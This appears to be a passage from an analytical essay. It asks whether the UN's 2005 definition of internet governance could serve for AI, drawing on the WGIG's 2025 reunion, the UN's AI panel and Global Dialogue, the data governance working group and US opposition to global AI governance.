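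The panel published its preliminary report on 1 July 2026. Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) lists seven areas of findings, including advances in AI, economic effects, security and human rights. The seventh is "management, governance and reliability", so the panel treats governance as a subject for evidence, but Xinhua mentions no definition of AI governance among the findings. The panel's co-chairs, Yoshua Bengio and Maria Ressa, described the report as a common baseline of evidence for governments, according to Mila, the Montreal research institute that Bengio founded.

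Governments, companies and civil society groups met for the first Global Dialogue in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. Its official purpose was to discuss international cooperation, share best practices and hold open discussions on AI governance, as quoted in Digital Watch's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance inaugural meeting*. Fudan University describes it as a platform where states, industry, academics and social organisations speak "on equal footing", the phrase Kleinwächter had failed to get into the 2005 definition. However, the programme included high-level segments for governments as well as exchanges open to all groups.

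The Dialogue had four themes: the opportunities and implications of AI, unequal access to it, safety and trustworthiness, and human rights. The meaning of AI governance was not a theme, although HLAB-AI had suggested discussing terminology at such a meeting. There is no sign that participants agreed on a definition. The panel's next opportunity to propose the definition Kleinwächter asked for would be its next annual report, which will inform the second Dialogue, scheduled for New York in May 2027 (United Nations, 2026).

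## Would the same approach work for AI governance?

### Is AI a separate thing?

In *Rethinking AI Governance*, Mueller (2024) rejects an assumption behind any definition of AI governance, that people can govern AI separately from the rest of computing. He regards what people call AI as a range of uses of one worldwide "digital ecosystem" of computing devices, networks, digitised data and software. He argues that AI applications improved as all four of these improved, and that every problem now blamed on AI had already arisen on the internet or elsewhere in computing. He therefore calls AI governance "just digital governance" and sees no clear line between governing AI and governing the whole ecosystem.

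In *It's Just Distributed Computing*, Mueller also compares five proposals for governing AI with the four parts of the ecosystem. He finds that controlling what AI can do would require controlling all four parts, which he calls "total control of distributed computing". He prefers rules for particular applications of machine learning.

The WGIG's members heard similar doubts. At the 2025 reunion, which Digital Watch recorded, Drake recalled people asking whether internet governance existed and whether the term made sense. The WGIG described an activity and sorted the issues involved, without proving that the internet was separate from telephone networks, trade or copyright. A group on AI could do the same. Under an equally broad definition, the application-specific rules that Mueller prefers would count as AI governance, so his objection is partly about terminology.

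The comparison is weaker on one point, because AI has nothing like the internet's common protocols and single system of addresses. These let people agree on what was connected to the internet while disagreeing about how to govern it. Work on data governance shows how hard it is to draw a boundary around AI. In a brief for a UN working group, the Global Partnership for Sustainable Development Data calls data governance "foundational to, yet distinct from, governing AI". But it applies data governance to training data, model parameters, outputs and user prompts, as well as to the pay of workers who label data. That leaves a rather small part of AI governance outside data governance, as Mueller would expect.

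A definition with a badly placed boundary does the most harm when it has legal force. India's 2023 data protection law excludes publicly available personal data. *Data Governance for Development* (2026), a submission by the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies (ODET), describes a consultation in Bangalore where participants could not say what protection such data should have when developers use it to train AI. The exclusion was reasonable before AI companies wanted the data. A working definition is less risky because nobody loses a legal right if it is wrong.

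Two days after he proposed a new working group at the reunion, Drake raised a more practical doubt at another session of the same forum. According to Digital Watch's session report, *WS #187 Bridging Internet AI Governance From Theory to Practice* (2025), he warned against assuming "that there's a functional demand" for international AI governance just because the technology and its problems exist. He wanted people to specify which aspects of AI need governing, and suggested a matrix showing which properties of the internet apply to which uses of AI. In 2003 the demand was clear because governments were deadlocked and needed a way out.

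### What did the broad definition achieve?

Vittorio Bertola, who had been the WGIG's youngest member, gave the harshest assessment at the reunion. He thought the narrow part of the definition had worked well, because nobody was really unhappy with how names and addresses were managed, but the broad part had not. He said members had been naive to believe that bringing everyone together would settle economic and social questions. Companies made money by turning the internet into walled gardens, closed services that are hard to leave, and "nobody could stop them because we had no stick". He blamed this for the European Union's turn from open governance to hard law. He also cited a recent British survey in which, as he remembered it, half of young people said they would be better off if the internet did not exist.

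The survey is poor evidence about a definition, since people can dislike the internet for many reasons. Bertola's main complaint is also more about the IGF than about the definition. The WGIG's wording covers binding rules as well as voluntary ones, so it includes the EU's laws, and governments at Tunis denied the IGF any binding power. But his complaint is a fair warning to anyone who expects a definition of AI governance to change how companies behave, because naming the private sector as a participant in internet governance gave nobody any power over it.

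The narrow part probably worked because ICANN has leverage. Anyone who wants a working top-level domain needs an entry in the root zone. Nobody had similar leverage over social media companies. The nearest equivalent for AI may be the supply of advanced chips, which a few companies and the governments that regulate them control.

Baher Esmat, a former member who works for ICANN, defended a forum that makes no decisions. He told the reunion that this was "not a bug in the system" and that the founders had intended it so that everyone could take part on an equal footing. He also thought the broad definition had allowed the IGF to take up subjects the working group had not foreseen, including AI. As an example of what such a forum can do, Echeberría said that in 2013 the IGF was the first place in the world to hold an open discussion of surveillance after Edward Snowden's revelations.

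However, such a forum only has influence if people with power attend and listen. When Mark Zuckerberg announced in January 2025 that Meta would cut back content moderation, Kleinwächter's first thought was that Zuckerberg should come to the IGF and explain himself. The forum could not make him do so. From the floor, Hadia Elminiawi asked why governments should take an interest if formal decisions are made elsewhere, in bodies such as the ITU. Fernández González, who thought he might be the only government representative in the room, replied that officials could learn about problems in their own countries at the forum. Kurbalija said governments stayed away because they were "not finding answers to their questions".

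The incentive problem may be worse for AI. At the session on AI two days later, Pisanty asked why companies such as OpenAI, Google and Meta would come together and agree to limit themselves. He preferred to apply existing rules for automated systems. Governments could enforce these without waiting for a definition, but only where such rules exist.

### Risk, autonomy and concentration

In the statement he reprinted on CircleID, Kleinwächter himself sees two main differences between AI and the internet. The first is risk. Twenty-five years ago, he wrote, people saw the internet mainly as an opportunity and worried mostly about the technical security of networks. Engineers could run it from day to day without much danger. He thinks AI's risks are higher and political, so AI needs rules "much more" than the internet did. He cited the historian Yuval Noah Harari, who compared AI to a knife that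 can make other knives beyond human control, and the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, who compared AI regulation to the rules requiring cars to have brakes and steering wheels.

The second difference Kleinwächter sees is autonomy. An institution was always responsible for the internet's servers and registries, even where procedures were automatic. An autonomous weapon might recognise a person's face and decide to kill them. He wants a human to make such decisions.

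Both are good reasons for stricter rules, but the WGIG's definition doesn't specify how strict rules should be. A treaty banning autonomous weapons and a voluntary code for their makers would both count as AI governance. Autonomy is harder to fit with the definition's list of actors, because under that definition governments, companies or civil society groups apply the rules. If an AI system decides which users to ban from a website, one can still say that the company running it is applying its own policy, but this is less convincing if nobody at the company knows how the system makes its decisions.

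Speakers at the 2025 session on AI were more concerned about concentration of control. Pari Esfandiari, one of the chairs, contrasted the internet's open protocols with AI models that are "gated, opaque and controlled by a handful of actors". Sandrine Elmi Hersi of the French telecoms regulator worried about diversity of content, since a chatbot may give a single answer where a search engine offers hundreds of pages. Renata Mielli, who coordinates Brazil's Internet Steering Committee, thought some internet principles would apply to AI but that network neutrality, the rule that networks treat all traffic alike, might not, because AI systems are never neutral.

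Vint Cerf, who helped design the internet's core protocols and works for a company with large investments in AI, agreed that the two were different but thought AI was less centralised than this suggests. He said that users adapt a language model to their own needs whenever they interact with it, and that new protocols may let AI agents from different companies work together.

Part of the contrast between AI and the internet comes from comparing AI today with the internet as it used to be. The walled gardens Bertola describes exist on the internet too, and the WGIG's definition applies to them because it never required the internet to be open or decentralised. Concentration is a bigger problem for Kleinwächter's version, which makes open source and open data part of what AI governance ought to be. Elminiawi questioned whether making all AI models fully open source was realistic, or even desirable,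 and suggested requiring only that their safety guardrails be open.

Concentration would also make it harder to find members for a new working group who were both well informed and independent. In 2004 many of the people who understood the internet's addresses and protocols worked for non-profit registries, universities and standards bodies, but much of the expertise on the most advanced AI is inside the companies that the group would be discussing.

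### Putting "AI" in place of "Internet"

We can test the 2005 definition by replacing "Internet" with "AI". AI governance would then mean governments, the private sector and civil society, in their respective roles, making and applying shared principles, norms, rules, decision-making procedures and programmes that shape how AI develops and how people use it. The three cases below are hypothetical and do not come from the WGIG or its former members.

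A national AI law easily fits the WGIG's definition, whose wording covers national as well as international arrangements. Suppose a parliament requires companies to test AI systems before selling them to hospitals. The law shapes how people use AI. A government made it, and the WGIG counted rules made by one group alone. The law is also "shared" in the sense of the WGIG's Background Report, because companies and hospitals in that country know that it exists and applies to them.

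**One state's chip export controls.** Suppose a government forbids its companies to sell advanced AI chips to a rival country. This could shape the development of AI more than most AI laws do. The chipmakers recognise that the rule applies to them, so they and their government share it. The rival government knows about the rule and is affected by it, but may deny that anyone had the right to impose it. The controls probably still count under the Background Report's test, which does not require consent. The US government's control of the root zone file counted even though other governments resented it. In ordinary English, though, few people would call a rule "shared" when its purpose is to keep something from one of the parties.

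Suppose an AI company decides not to release any model that fails certain safety tests. If it publishes the policy or writes it into contracts with customers, the definition covers it because other people can recognise it. If only a few managers know of the policy, it is hard to say who shares it, although it may have just as much effect on which models reach the public.

The Background Report's reading of "shared" excludes only rules that the people concerned have never heard of, and perhaps rules they refuse to accept as applying to them. Kleinwächter's stricter reading would exclude the export controls and most internal company policies, and therefore some of the decisions that matter most for AI.

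A group writing a definition for AI could avoid the ambiguity by using "recognised" instead of "shared". It would still have to decide whether secret company policies count, and it would lose "shared", the word Kleinwächter values most.

### Two later UN working groups

The UN has set up other mixed working groups since 2005, and they have found it harder to agree. The working group on enhanced cooperation, for example, ended without agreement in 2018. At the reunion, Jimson Olufuye recalled that a representative in that group had accused the private sector of wanting to take over government's work. He said he had replied that business was helping governments meet their responsibilities to citizens, and that he never heard the accusation again.

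Better relations did not lead to a report. Olufuye thought the group might have produced one if it had accepted 99 per cent agreement, or had set out the remaining options as the WGIG did. This is plausible, though it is only one participant's view. But a list of options might not have led to action, since governments adopted none of the WGIG's four models of oversight.

A closer comparison for AI is the current working group on data governance, which governments requested in the Global Digital Compact. According to Digital Watch's *UN CSTD WG on data governance*, the group has 27 state members and 27 others: eight from business, eight from civil society, seven academics and four from the technical community. This is close to the WGIG's even split. But its government seats belong to states, including the United States, China, India and Brazil. The WGIG's officials served in a personal capacity,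 and none came from the US government.

The presence of states slowed the start. At the first meeting, in May 2025, members set aside the draft terms of reference and started over. The United States opposed mentioning the UN's development goals. It argued that data governance was a national matter, so the group should share information and build skills instead of writing universal principles. According to UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development body, the US delegation also opposed an interim report and wanted a single output.

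Many members then wanted to record differing views where they could not reach consensus, but the United States insisted that even summaries of dissent needed everyone's approval. Members settled this in July. Under UNCTAD's *Terms of Reference*, the group works by consensus, and where that fails the chair adds a "Chair's note" to the report. The note must be balanced and not present any view as that of a majority or minority. This resembles how the WGIG set out its four models, except that the chair describes the positions, while in 2005 the people who held them did much of the drafting.

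The group has also come close to working on a definition. In May 2025 its secretariat asked for volunteers to write three papers, one of them on how different frameworks define data and data governance. More than 20 people or organisations offered to help. Some members objected to the deadlines and wanted to agree the terms of reference first, so the chair, Péter Major of Hungary, paused the papers. The group later divided its work into four tracks, on principles, interoperability, sharing the benefits of data, and data flows. None of these tracks includes defining data governance.

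Starting with principles caused its own problem. After the first meetings, governments asked for practical examples, which ODET took as a sign that discussion of principles "had outrun the available operational evidence". It responded with a workshop in February 2026, where members met people who run shared data projects, including one in Malawi that lets people report emergencies by voice from basic mobile phones. The WGIG had less of this problem because it began with its inventory of issues.

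Major has since died, and the bureau of the group's parent commission nominated Guilherme de Aguiar Patriota, a Brazilian ambassador, as interim chair. UNCTAD's *6th meeting of the UN CSTD multi-stakeholder working group on data governance* (2026) lists a first full draft of the progress report on the agenda for June 2026. The group was still preparing the report when it scheduled another meeting for 4 and 5 November, according to UNCTAD's *8th meeting of the UN CSTD multi-stakeholder working group on data governance* (2026). The WGIG finished much faster, but it had the Tunis summit as a deadline, and no delegation could block its work on instructions from home.

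### US opposition

A working group on AI would face a more basic refusal from the United States. In February 2026, the same month the country voted against the members of the Scientific Panel, Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, told an AI summit in New Delhi, "We totally reject global governance of AI," as quoted by CircleID. He argued that AI could not lead to a brighter future under "bureaucracies and centralized control".

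A partial answer is that in 2005 the US government was determined to keep its control of the root zone file, yet it accepted the definition, which did not affect that control. Kratsios's objection also resembles the old belief that governance means government. Under the WGIG's wording, an American law or an American company's safety standards would count as AI governance, even with no UN agency involved. A definition that made this clear might be easier for the US government to accept than a new institution.

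But in 2005 everyone agreed that someone had to run the internet, and the US government was negotiating over who. In the position Kratsios described, the US rejects AI governance itself, at least at the global level, and US objections in the data governance group suggest the same. Governments that dislike a UN process can also go elsewhere. Kleinwächter lists as alternatives the AI summits that began at Bletchley Park in Britain in 2023, the OECD's partnership on AI and the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization that China has proposed for Shanghai.

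The General Assembly could adopt a definition over US objections, as it did when it approved the panel's members. The Tunis definition, by contrast, was useful because the United States and its critics both accepted it. Even that agreement is under some strain. According to Kleinwächter, more than a dozen states expressed dissatisfaction with the December 2025 text that reaffirmed it.
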